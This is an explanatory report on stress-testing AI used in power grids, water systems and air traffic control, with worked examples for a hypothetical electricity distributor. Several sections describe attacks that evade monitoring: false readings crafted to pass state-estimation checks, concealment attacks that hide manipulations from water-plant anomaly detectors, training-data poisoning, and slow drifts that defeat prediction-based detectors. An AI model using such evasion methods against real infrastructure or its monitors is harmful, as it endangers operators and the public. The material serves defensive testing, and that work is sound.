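Testers can use ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, to decide which attacks to try. The catalogue is maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It groups techniques by the attacker's aim at each step, such as gaining access or avoiding detection, and includes case studies.

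The distributor's testers could start with a diagram of every route by which data, code and model files reach the forecaster. For each route, they would look up the ATLAS techniques that might apply, turn the relevant ones into tests and record why they rejected the others. For instance, a technique that needs unlimited queries does not apply if outsiders cannot query the forecaster, but it becomes relevant if the distributor moves the model to a public cloud service.

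ATLAS is better for identifying possible attacks than for judging how common they are. The ATLAS cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe are demonstrations in which researchers fooled malware detectors and an email filter, and none led to real attacks. The cases also don't involve pumps or substations, so plant engineers have to add their own.

Real attackers may use cruder methods than researchers do. The NIST taxonomy describes a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. About 100 were deliberate attempts to fool the detector, and their makers used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images rather than mathematical optimisation. The distributor should therefore also test what happens when someone repeats yesterday's weather data or sets every temperature to the same value.

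### Why false readings have to fit the plant

In image recognition, an attacker can change any pixel a little and still have a valid picture, but readings from a physical plant have to agree with each other. Suppose a substation receives 20 megawatts and sends 12 down one line and 8 down another. If an intruder changes the 12 to 15, the outgoing flows add up to 23 and no longer match the 20 coming in. If the intruder also changes the incoming figure to 23, the mismatch disappears, and only another measurement, such as the total from customers' meters on the first line, would reveal the false reading.

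Electricity control rooms run a larger version of this check, called state estimation. In its simplified linear form, the readings z depend on the state of the network x, the network's layout H and measurement noise e:

z = Hx + e

The software estimates the state x and raises an alarm if the readings differ too much from what that estimate implies. If an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is a false shift in the state, the software estimates x + c and the mismatch does not change. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* on a simulated 14-node grid, where the attack changed the mismatch by only about 10⁻¹⁴. The attacker needs to know the grid's layout and control all the affected readings, which is a strong assumption. An attack designed with the linear model also generally leaves some mismatch under the full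 equations for alternating current.

*Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026) describes test attacks that push the grid's estimated state as far from the truth as possible while obeying the power-flow equations, staying below the alarm thresholds and respecting its operating limits. A realistic test has to include these constraints. Random noise would be much easier to generate, but the existing checks might catch most of it.

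The hypothetical distributor can see the difference by running four versions of its test. It already checks whether neighbouring weather stations agree and switches to the old method when they disagree. In each version, the true demand at the target substation is 20 megawatts.

| Changes to three temperature readings, up to 2°C each | Forecast used | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 19.3 MW | 3.5% too low |
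| The most harmful changes, with the consistency check turned off | 16.8 MW | 16% too low |
| The same changes, with the check turned on | 19.0 MW, from the old method | 5% too low |
| The most harmful changes that pass the check | 18.2 MW | 9% too low |

The 16% figure overstates the danger because the check would reject those readings, while 5% is too low because it is based on an attacker who knows nothing about the check. The distributor should plan for an error of 9%, or 1.8 megawatts, either by keeping that much spare capacity on cold evenings or by getting temperatures from a second supplier.

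### Experiments on water systems

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) remains a useful model for this kind of test. The researchers tried to hide attacks on water networks from a neural network trained to reproduce normal sensor readings. This detector raised an alarm when its reproduction differed too much from the readings it received.

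The researchers used two datasets. BATADAL comes from a simulated water network and contains 43 sensor and equipment readings and 14 attacks. WADI comes from a real test plant in Singapore, and the researchers used its data from 82 sensors and 15 attacks. They measured recall, the share of attack periods that the detector flagged. When the attacks were not concealed, recall was only 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI.

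An attacker who controlled every reading could replay data from a normal day, which cut recall to 0 on BATADAL and 0.07 on WADI. Replay often worked badly when the attacker controlled only some of the readings, because the old values did not fit the current values of the others. On BATADAL, replaying readings from a selected group of sensors raised more alarms than doing nothing, unless the group included at least 40 of the 43 sensors.

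Attacks that accounted for how the sensor readings were related needed to alter far fewer sensors. On WADI, a white-box attacker who altered 4 of the 82 sensors reduced recall from 0.68 to 0.12. The researchers also tested a more realistic limit, in which the attacker controlled only the sensors connected to one local controller.

| Attacker with the sensors of one controller | Recall on BATADAL | Recall on WADI |
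|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Black-box attack based on normal data | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| White-box attack | 0.34 | 0.12 |

Replay attacks did well on BATADAL here, even though one controller has far fewer than 40 sensors. Which sensors an attacker controls can therefore matter more than how many, so testers should base sensor groups on the plant's real wiring and network. The black-box attacker, when it controlled all the sensors, reduced recall to 0.24 after learning from only 16 hours of normal WADI records.

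Erba and colleagues then ran the detector live at the test plant. It caught four of five physical manipulations, but none when the researchers disguised the sensor readings. The disguise relied on control of all the sensors, so the trial shows that the method is fast enough for real use, but not that an intruder with limited access would do as well.

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 detectors on water treatment data from SWaT, another test plant in Singapore. The detectors learn only from normal operation, so the researchers poisoned the training data by adding attack records as if they were normal, in amounts equal to between 1% and 10% of the number of normal records. They scored each detector with F1, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum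 of 1.

| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Largest loss of F1 in any test |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (neural network for sequences) | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor (compares a reading with its nearest neighbours) | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Principal component analysis (learns the main patterns in the data) | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest (separates unusual readings with random splits) | 0.733 | 0.000 |

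The detectors that were most accurate on clean data were often the most fragile. Adding 1% of attack records, chosen at random, cut the LSTM autoencoder's score from 0.881 to about 0.440. An operator that looked only at scores on clean data would have chosen the LSTM autoencoder. However, principal component analysis lost very little in any of the tests and took about one-ninetieth of the time to train.

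The experiment may exaggerate the damage to detectors that rely on nearest neighbours. The researchers split most of the data at random, so the poisoned training set could contain readings taken moments before or after those in the test set. A detector that has learned to accept one will also accept the other. The researchers also assumed that the data used to set the alarm threshold stayed clean, which favours the operator. Random noise in the training records did little harm, but they tested only one noise level.

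### Experiments on grid forecasts

The closest published match to the hypothetical forecaster comes from Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*. They altered the weather data going into two neural networks that forecast demand, then traced how the false forecasts affected a plan to restore power after a blackout. The simulated power network had 123 nodes and split into four small grids, each with its own generators.

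The method changed only the weather values that influenced the forecast most. With 10 altered values, it increased the forecasters' squared error by an average of 2.4 to 3.4 times as much as a standard attack did. The next table gives the smallest number of altered values that made the restoration plan fail in each grid.

| Grid | Altered weather values | Load left without power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure found | 0% |
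| 2 | 6 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 81.0% |

These outcomes depended on the generators as well as on the forecast error. In the fourth grid, the plan failed when demand was 2,844 kilowatts instead of the expected 2,822, a difference of less than 1%, because the generators could not increase their output quickly enough. In the first grid, the generators had enough spare capacity to absorb the error.

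This result depends as much on the restoration plan as on the forecaster. Chao and colleagues assumed that the forecasts were accurate before the attack, but real forecasts are commonly off by more than 1%. A plan with so little margin would probably fail even without an attacker. The operator should add reserve capacity before it spends money hardening the forecasting model.

The attack also had more freedom than a real intruder might have. The researchers limited the size of each change but did not require the altered weather to stay consistent from hour to hour. *FABLE* (2025) criticises earlier tests of energy forecasters for ignoring how weather at one place relates to weather nearby.

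An attacker might get round such consistency checks by tampering with the weather observations used to make the forecast. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) reports that small, carefully chosen changes to these observations can alter an AI weather model's forecasts of extreme events while barely changing the statistics of the input. The temperatures the distributor received would then all come from the same false forecast, so they could still agree with each other. Comparing the forecast with one from a second supplier that uses different observations or a different kind of model would be a better check than comparing neighbouring stations.

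### Experiments on grid calculations and control

Some operators want neural networks to replace slow calculations of power flow. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) searched for operating conditions in which the true voltage would be dangerously low but the network would predict a higher one. The true voltage had to be at or below 0.90 of its normal value, below the lower limit of 0.94. The search succeeded in 64 of 90 cases, with errors of 0.04 to 0.06, and usually had to change no more than two inputs. Harmful inputs may still exist in the other 26 cases, because a search can miss them.

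Testers of AI that controls a power grid can add an opponent to the simulation. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) tested a control agent on a 14-node network while a second program disturbed the grid readings it received. The researchers could then map which readings the agent was most sensitive to, including those for the power lines and the load at one substation. An operator could use such a map to decide which sensors to protect first.

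Other opponents disconnect power lines. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that control agents struggle in such tests, but also cites earlier work in which losing certain lines left the network almost impossible for any controller to operate. Testers should therefore run a conventional controller, or an exhaustive search where the network is small enough, against the same opponent to see what was achievable.

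Training with an opponent may make models more robust. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025), agents trained this way earned lower rewards, but their results varied less between runs. The researchers took the lower variation as a sign of more robust behaviour. Training curves are weak evidence of robustness here, because one group of agents faced a harder task than the other. A fairer test would put both groups against an opponent that neither had met in training.

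### Why testers need to know the defence

An attacker who learns how a defence works will try to get round it, so testers have to do the same, which is called adaptive testing. Vassilev and colleagues describe a long series of defences that looked strong until someone designed attacks specifically for them. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 other defences.

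Many of these defences failed because they only made it hard to calculate the gradient, which shows how the output changes when each input changes slightly. Attack programs often use the gradient, so standard attacks stopped working even though the harmful inputs still existed. Attackers found those inputs again by approximating the gradient.

In power grid monitoring, one kind of detector predicts the next state of the network from recent ones and raises an alarm when its prediction errors add up. An attacker who knows this can introduce a false shift in the data so slowly that the detector adapts to it. Hoque and colleagues compared this detector with one that checks whether the state fits the usual pattern across the network, however fast it changes. On a simulated 118-node grid, with both detectors set to a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the pattern-based detector caught every attack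 that moved the state by at least 0.05 degrees of voltage angle per step. At 0.02 degrees per step, it caught 48% of attacks and the prediction-based detector caught 14%. An attacker who knew about the pattern check would try to imitate normal patterns, so a complete test would include such attacks.

Sometimes no improvement to the model would help, because the detector does not receive the data that the attacker changes. Hoque and colleagues used real control traffic to test a detector that received only the type and timing of messages. It caught 87% to 98% of the attacks that disturbed the structure of the traffic, but only 11% to 35% of those that changed the values inside the messages.

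In an adaptive test of the hypothetical forecaster, the distributor would give testers the model, the consistency check and its alarm threshold. Testers should measure the forecast that the control room finally uses, because an attack that triggers the fallback has a different effect from one that passes unnoticed. They should also gradually increase how much the attacker can change. If the damage does not grow, the search for attacks is probably poor and the defence may be weaker than it looks.

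Keeping a model's details secret is a weak defence, because employees leave, vendors suffer break-ins and attackers can practise on a similar model of their own. The black-box attacks on water detectors also worked without knowledge of the detector. It makes sense to report both results, using the white-box figure as an estimate of the worst case and the black-box figure for an outsider with limited access.

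### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack the model while it is learning and teach it the right answers for the manipulated inputs. For a model f with parameters θ, an input x, a correct answer y and a measure of error L, they look for the parameters that minimise:

Average over the training data of [the largest L(f(x + δ), y) for any permitted change δ]

At each step, a program searches for a harmful δ, and the training process adjusts θ to reduce the resulting error. The repeated searches make training computationally intensive, and adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on normal data. For example, it might cut the hypothetical forecaster's error under attack from 9% to 6% but raise its normal error from 3% to 3.4%, just within the distributor's 3.5% limit.

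How well training protects a model against attack depends on which changes to the input data the developers included. A forecasting model trained against false temperatures has not learned to handle false meter readings. Testers should use attacks that the developers did not use, or they will only measure how well the model resists the attacks used in training.

Erba and colleagues argue that the method does not suit detectors trained only on normal data, because the developers have no examples of attacks to label. Hoque and colleagues instead studied a detector trained on labelled attacks. Its average F1 was 0.88 to 0.96 on clean data, depending on how they split the data, and fell to 0.34 under their strongest attack. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing recovered part of the lost performance. The strongest attack ignored physical limits, so 0.34 is too pessimistic for a real grid,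 but a physically constrained attack on their simulated grid revealed the same weakness.

### Randomised smoothing and the certified radius

Even a thorough search can miss the most harmful input. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee for models that choose between categories, such as "overload" and "no overload". The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and reports the most common answer. A small deliberate change has little effect on how often each answer appears, because the noise already varies the inputs.

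Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how large a change the vote can withstand. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most common answer and pB the probability of the next most common. The certified radius is:

R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1:

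1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.
2. The difference is about 2.56.
3. R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

No change to the input smaller than 0.64 can alter the reported answer, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, measured in the model's own units. If the hypothetical distributor applied smoothing to its overload warning, and its developers had scaled all temperatures so that one unit equals 5°C, an intruder who changed only one temperature would have to change it by at least 3.2°C to alter the warning.

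The guarantee covers a smaller change at each sensor as the attacker controls more of them. A change of 2°C at one station is 0.4 units. At two stations the total is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57, which is inside the radius, but at three it is about 0.69, which is outside. The guarantee therefore does not cover the distributor's threat model, in which an intruder controls three stations. If an intruder could shift 100 readings equally, it would cover only about 0.3°C on each.

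Adding more noise does not necessarily solve this. If the distributor raised σ to 0.75 and the noise made the model less certain, so that pA fell to 0.8 and pB rose to 0.2, the radius would be about 0.63. Even at σ = 0.5, the noise typically shifts temperatures by 2.5°C, which could make the warning less accurate on ordinary days.

The system also has to estimate pA and pB from a limited number of noisy copies. If 900 out of 1,000 copies give the same answer, a cautious estimate of pA, at 99.9% confidence, is about 0.87. The radius then falls to about 0.56, which no longer covers the attack on two stations.

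The formula treats all changes of the same size alike, including combinations of temperatures that could never occur, so an attack outside the radius may still fail. The certificate does not protect against poisoned training data. Like a formal proof of stability, it also does not show that the answer is right. If the model wrongly answers "no overload" for 90% of the noisy copies, that wrong answer gets the same radius of 0.64.

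## How is resilience tested when the AI fails?

Attack tests and certificates make harmful errors less likely but do not eliminate them, so operators also need to test what happens to the service when the model is wrong or unavailable. These tests cover the model and the staff, equipment and older software around it.

### The resilience curve

Engineers draw a resilience curve by plotting a service's performance before, during and after a failure. Performance falls, stays low while the fallback carries the work, and recovers after repairs. The area between the curve and normal performance is the total loss:

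Loss = ∫ (normal performance − actual performance) dt, from the start of the failure to full recovery

For a forecast, where a higher number is worse, the calculation uses actual error minus normal error.

Suppose the hypothetical distributor's weather feed stops updating on a mild day, just before a cold spell. The outdated temperatures look plausible, so no alarm goes off, and staff work from forecasts that are 15% too low. They then switch to the old method, which has a 5% error, and engineers restore the forecaster 24 hours after the failure began. The table compares switching after one hour with switching after eight.

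| Error above the normal 3% | Fallback after 1 hour | Fallback after 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 12 points × 1 hour = 12 | 12 points × 8 hours = 96 |
| On the old method | 2 points × 23 hours = 46 | 2 points × 16 hours = 32 |
| Total, in point-hours | 58 | 128 |

At a substation drawing 20 megawatts, one point is 0.2 megawatts, so the totals come to 11.6 and 25.6 megawatt-hours of extra forecasting error.

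By this measure, the longer delay is only about twice as bad. But most of the 58 point-hours come from the long period on the old method, which may harm nobody. Suppose the substation has 2 megawatts of spare capacity. The old method's error of 1 megawatt fits within it, but the failed forecaster's error is 3 megawatts, so customers go short by 1 megawatt until staff switch methods and bring equipment back into service. They lose 1 megawatt-hour if that takes one hour and 8 if it takes eight. The distributor should therefore measure the loss as the electricity that customers did not receive. It should also report how deep the loss was and how long it lasted, because a short blackout and a long, harmless dip can have the same area.

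### Monitors and how much they restrict the AI

A runtime monitor can shorten the delay before the switch. The monitor architecture that Adelard set out for the UK nuclear regulator has three kinds. An environment monitor checks that the inputs and operating conditions are within the specified range, a health monitor checks for signs of trouble inside the model, such as low confidence, and a behaviour monitor checks the outputs against fixed bounds. For the frozen weather feed, an environment monitor could detect that the temperatures had not changed for hours, and a behaviour monitor that the forecast was far below the old method's.

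Adelard trusts health monitors least, because most are part of the AI or depend on its outputs. A model's confidence score is at best an approximation, and engineers should not use it as a probability in reliability calculations.

The architecture also separates the conditions in which the system is safe from those in which it is effective. In normal operation, it should be both. Tight bounds make it easier to show that a system is safe, but they remove some of the reasons for using AI. For example, if a monitor accepted only inputs that testers had already tried, the AI could no longer extrapolate to new ones.

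The hypothetical distributor faces this trade-off when it sets up a monitor to reject any forecast that differs too much from the old method's. The last column is based on the assumption that the two methods keep their usual errors of 3% and 5% on those forecasts.

| Largest difference allowed | Sound forecasts rejected | Dangerous forecasts caught | Average error in normal service |
|---|---|---|---|
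| 4% | 40% | 98% | 3.8% |
| 8% | 10% | 90% | 3.2% |
| 15% | 1% | 55% | 3.0% |

The strictest setting exceeds the distributor's 3.5% limit on average error, and the loosest misses nearly half of the dangerous forecasts. The middle setting is a reasonable choice, although its average error is probably higher than the table shows. The two methods differ most on unusual days, which may be when the forecaster is most useful.

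### A simple controller behind a complex one

When AI controls equipment, something else has to take over if the AI's output is rejected. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a solution called Simplex. A complex controller runs the plant while the plant stays within a "recovery region", the set of states from which a simple, thoroughly verified controller could still rescue it. Separate decision logic monitors the plant and switches to the simple controller before the plant leaves that region, because switching once the plant is already unsafe would be too late.

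A water tank shows how to work out the switching point. The AI runs the pump that fills the tank, and the simple controller can only stop it:

Switching level = overflow level − fill rate × (time between checks + time to stop the pump)

Suppose a tank overflows at 5 metres and the water rises 2 centimetres a minute. If the monitor checks the level every minute and the pump takes four minutes to stop, the switching level is 5 − 0.02 × (1 + 4) = 4.90 metres. If the monitor checks only every ten minutes, the switching level drops to 4.72 metres. If the gauge can read 5 centimetres too low, the operator has to subtract another 0.05 metres. More frequent checks and more accurate gauges therefore let the AI operate over a wider range of water levels without reducing safety.

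Adelard doubts that conventional systems can often replace an AI, since an operator with a good conventional solution would already be using it. It expects most handovers to go to people. This argument is convincing for a model that finds cracks in photographs of railway track. But in Simplex, the simple controller only has to do the job safely, not well. The tank's cut-off and the distributor's old method are both worse than the AI at the normal task, but good enough to use when it fails.

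The fallback also depends on whether the service has a safe state. A train can usually stop, and a pumping station can stop until the tank runs dry. An electricity network has no safe state, because cutting the power is the harm its operator is trying to prevent. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) notes that people are physically too slow to stop some cascading electrical failures, so the fallback for those has to be automatic. The paper would require human approval for decisions with serious consequences, such as how to restore service, and would have people set the goals and limits in a crisis.

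### Making the system fail on purpose

Monitors and fallbacks can also fail, often because they share something with the AI. A monitor that runs on the same server as the forecaster will fail if that server fails. Testers look for such weaknesses by causing failures deliberately, first on a test copy and then, where it is safe, in the live service.

| Test | What the distributor's testers do | What they may discover |
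|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Freeze the weather feed, delay the forecasts past 4 p.m. or replace them with plausible low ones | Faults that neither the monitor nor the staff notice |
| Forced failover | Switch to the old method on an ordinary day and use it for a week | An expired licence, missing data or staff who have forgotten the procedure |
| Loss of a cloud or vendor | Block every connection to the supplier for a day | An "independent" fallback that gets its weather data through the same account |
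| Staff exercise | Plant a bad forecast in a training simulator | Confusion about who may order the switch |

The cloud test should allow for a long outage. *Has Iran Exposed Everything?* (Miller, 2026) discusses the Iranian strikes of 1 March 2026 on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A damaged building takes much longer to restore than a crashed program. If a vendor goes out of business or withdraws a model, the operator may never get the model back.

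Testers should also test the switch back to the AI. If the forecaster restarts with several days of meter readings missing, its first forecasts may be poor. A monitor with a single error threshold may also switch back and forth when the error hovers around that threshold, so operators often set a stricter condition for returning to the AI than for leaving it.

A few successful drills are weak evidence of reliability. If the distributor's failover works ten times out of ten, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 successes in a row, or almost five years of monthly drills. Early drills are more useful for finding faults than for estimating how often the fallback will work.

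Testers also need to time each stage of the response. Adelard separates suspecting a problem, reporting it, confirming the error, finding its cause, stopping further harm and correcting the fault. Suppose that in the distributor's eight-hour delay, six hours passed before anyone doubted the forecast, staff then spent 90 minutes finding a manager who could approve the switch, and the switch took 30 minutes. Faster software could save at most 30 minutes, while a better monitor could save most of the six hours. Staff could also have switched without knowing that the weather feed had frozen, because stopping the harm does not depend on finding the cause.

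### How well people notice a failure and take over

Many fallback plans end with a person taking control, and experiments suggest this is a weak point. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched for engine faults. The system sometimes missed a fault. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at catching these misses when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. When watching for faults was their only task, they caught the misses very efficiently. The distributor's staff are more like the people who did badly, because they have other work and a forecaster that is right nearly every day.

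Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance but made people perform worse when the automation failed, particularly once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Adelard draws the same boundary between its "information" and "advice" levels of autonomy, but rates both as low risk. If the distributor lets its forecaster recommend which circuits to switch off, it should repeat the staff exercises even though the risk rating stays the same.

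Some skills fade more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. An exercise in which staff only press the fallback button would therefore not test the skills most likely to have faded. Once a quarter, the distributor could have its staff plan a whole day's repairs without the forecaster and compare the plans with those of earlier years.

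These studies cover aviation or laboratory tasks. Control-room staff may do better because they work in teams and know their network, but they may do worse in a real emergency. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that stress narrows attention and that a constant stream of AI alerts can delay people's responses. They call for more simulator training and exercises, but give no measurements of how much these would help.

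Exercises should include good forecasts as well as bad ones. A team that rejects all 10 bad forecasts but also 20 of 40 good ones has learned to distrust the forecaster without learning to recognise its errors.

### Tests on simulated power grids

AI4REALNET is a European research project that develops and tests AI for electricity, railway and air traffic control rooms. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027, according to the AI-on-Demand Platform's *AI4REALNET* page. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports that the project's evaluation plan has 62 measures and 12 scenarios. Some measures cover recovery after simulated faults and attacks, and others cover staff workload and trust. The researchers use an open simulator for each sector, so other teams can repeat the tests.

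*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, the study that disturbed the readings of a control agent on a 14-node grid, has the project's clearest published results on resilience. The researchers compared the agent's reward, its score for running the grid well, with and without the disturbance. They measured how long the reward took to fall to its lowest point, how long it took to recover and the area between the two reward curves. They averaged the results over 35 runs of up to 28 simulated days. The table gives the times in hours, converted from five-minute steps.

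| Disturbance | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Hours to lowest point | Hours to recover | Area per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults, 20% chance of a new one at each step | 6.1 | 40 | 44 | 47 |
| Random faults, 40% chance | 14.8 | 36 | 40 | 146 |
| Random faults, 100% chance | 33.7 | 36 | 34 | 78 |
| Small calculated changes at every step | 1.7 | 40 | 39 | 10 |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 53.4 | 35 | 43 | 109 |

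The agent coped well with the small calculated changes. The trained attacker did far more damage, cutting the time before a blackout to less than 30% of normal. Yet the area for this attacker is smaller than the area for random faults at 40%, probably because a run ends when the grid fails, so the hours after a blackout add nothing to the area. An operator that uses this measure should count the rest of the planned period as a complete loss.

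The recovery times are also hard to interpret. They are similar for mild and severe disturbances, so they may partly reflect the ordinary rise and fall of demand on the simulated grid. No monitor, conventional controller or person could step in during these runs, so the results describe how well the agent recovers by itself, which is only part of a service's resilience.

The failure of an AI tool is easier to manage when the tool only makes suggestions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, from the grid company TenneT, as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It suggests ways to reroute power through substations. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that even simple strategies of this kind could reduce line congestion by 10% to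 20%. If GridOptions failed, staff would lose some or all of that benefit but could still use their other methods, provided they had kept in practice.

### An air traffic exam for AI

Air traffic control has no safe state in which everything stops, so trainee controllers learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to two software agents from Project Bluebird, a British project separate from AI4REALNET. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses optimisation to search for efficient flight paths.

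The agents took an adapted version of an exam from NATS, the UK air traffic company. Each controlled simulated traffic in three 30-minute exercises that its developers had not seen, while instructors graded it. A separate assessor then decided whether each agent had reached the required standard in four skills, including coordination, which means handing aircraft over to neighbouring airspace as agreed.

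| Agent and date of exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk after revisions, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Falcon never let two aircraft get closer than the permitted distance, but it still failed on safety. According to the assessor, Hawk also kept aircraft apart throughout, but it gave one unsafe instruction and failed six times to ensure that they would stay apart. If the software had crashed at one of those moments, safety would have depended on someone else acting in time. A test that counted only losses of separation would have given both agents a perfect score.

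The grades depend on human judgement, so Carvell and colleagues also had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 exercises, some performed by trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is well above chance, but instructors could still disagree on borderline cases. The exam did not cover radio communication, human factors or the handover from an agent to a human controller. An operator would need to test that handover before using such an agent.

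### When many operators depend on the same supplier

An operator can pass all these tests and still have a plan that fails when its neighbours are in trouble too. Pendleton and colleagues, in their December 2026 paper for Carnegie, worry that infrastructure is coming to depend on AI from a handful of private companies. AI also depends on infrastructure, because its data centres need power, water and telecoms. An AI tool bought to help restore electricity could therefore be unavailable during a blackout. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) likewise warns that disruption at data centres could cascade into other critical systems.

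Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually replace workers, leaving fewer people able to step in. They want to use established methods for making new technology resilient, starting now, before changes become too expensive or impractical. Kolasky, one of Pendleton's two co-authors, separately calls in *From Code to Concrete* for stress tests of the infrastructure behind AI, so that one failed component does not bring down whole systems.

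Large suppliers may be more reliable than the alternatives, but one failure can affect many customers at once. Ten hypothetical distributors whose own servers each fail for 20 hours a year, at unrelated times, lose 200 hours in total. If they all move to one cloud that fails for five hours a year, they lose only 50 hours in total, but all ten lose service during the same five hours. The cloud is better if each distributor can manage alone for that long, but it may be worse if they rely on borrowing staff or buying power from one another in an emergency.

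Using several suppliers would reduce the common dependence, but operators would have to pay for and test more than one system, which small operators may not be able to afford. Different models may also share training data, weather forecasts or a data centre. Some encouraging evidence suggests that operators can replace one vendor's model with another's. In *AgentiGrid*, Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues (2026) built an agent that runs fault studies on a simulated grid of 10,000 nodes. Its results were consistent with human work whichever of four vendors' models it used. However, they tried only two kinds of study, and neither involved controlling a live grid.

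Rules written for today's models could also be outdated in a few years. That is a good reason to avoid detailed technical requirements for models, but a much weaker reason to delay requirements for fallbacks, because a distributor needs a way to plan without AI forecasts whatever kind of model it uses.

It is also unclear who would be in charge. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes that the US government designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA leading on its cybersecurity. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that choosing a lead agency could be difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have significant roles in AI policy.

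An operator cannot run a stress test by switching off a cloud service that thousands of other customers use. But a group of operators could all block their own connections to it on the same afternoon. This would show them whether their fallback plans rely on the same backup supplier or the same few engineers.

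## What changes when the system is a language model or an agent?

Shared suppliers also rent out language models and agents, which need different tests from a forecaster. Suppose the distributor is considering an agent that reads each day's forecasts, looks up equipment manuals and drafts the next day's repair orders, which staff must approve. The forecaster turns a fixed set of readings into 400 numbers, and testers can compare each number with actual demand. The agent can receive any text from staff, manuals and alarm logs, and several repair plans may be acceptable. Testers therefore have no single right answer to measure error against, and they cannot divide the possible inputs into cells as they can with temperatures.

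The agent may answer the same request differently each time, so one successful test shows little. It uses tools, such as a database search or the order system, so a mistake can change something outside the model. A vendor that hosts the model can replace it after the assessment, leaving the distributor with results for a version it no longer uses.

### Tests built from the operator's own procedures

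A high score in a general exam is weak evidence that an agent can follow one distributor's switching rules. The distributor's engineers should write a fixed set of test tasks (a task suite) based on their own procedures and past repair plans. Each task needs conditions that software can check. For example, a plan must leave enough capacity for the forecast peak and must never take both transformers at a substation out of service. Some tasks should leave out a manual or include contradictory readings, so that the right response is to stop and ask.

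*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) scores agents with a program that recalculates the engineering quantities in each answer. The program does not score the written explanation, because a fluent explanation can accompany a plan that breaks a generator's limits. The benchmark creates fresh test cases from a private random seed, so they could not have appeared in any model's training data. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a whole grid study. The agent chooses its tools, runs simulations and submits a report, and a hidden program recalculates the physics.

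The checking program can be wrong too. In one of Trashchenkov's cases, three agents located a fault in the same section of a line, and the program marked them all wrong because of an error in its model of the fault indicators. The reference solution contained the same error, so the benchmark's self-checks had passed. Trashchenkov recommends inspecting the test whenever every agent fails it in the same way.

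### Repeated runs and compounding errors

Suppose testers give an agent 100 tasks, five times each, and 490 of the 500 runs succeed. Two very different agents could have this same 98% success rate.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 490 of 500 | 490 of 500 |
| Pattern of failures | Two tasks fail every time | Ten tasks fail once in five runs |
| Tasks that succeed in all five runs | 98% | 90% |
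| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The last row uses a measure from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. If p is the share of runs in which a task succeeds, then:

Outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Agent A is easier to manage because engineers can identify the two tasks it fails and give them to someone else. If testers ran each task once, they would see just two of agent B's ten unreliable tasks fail on average.

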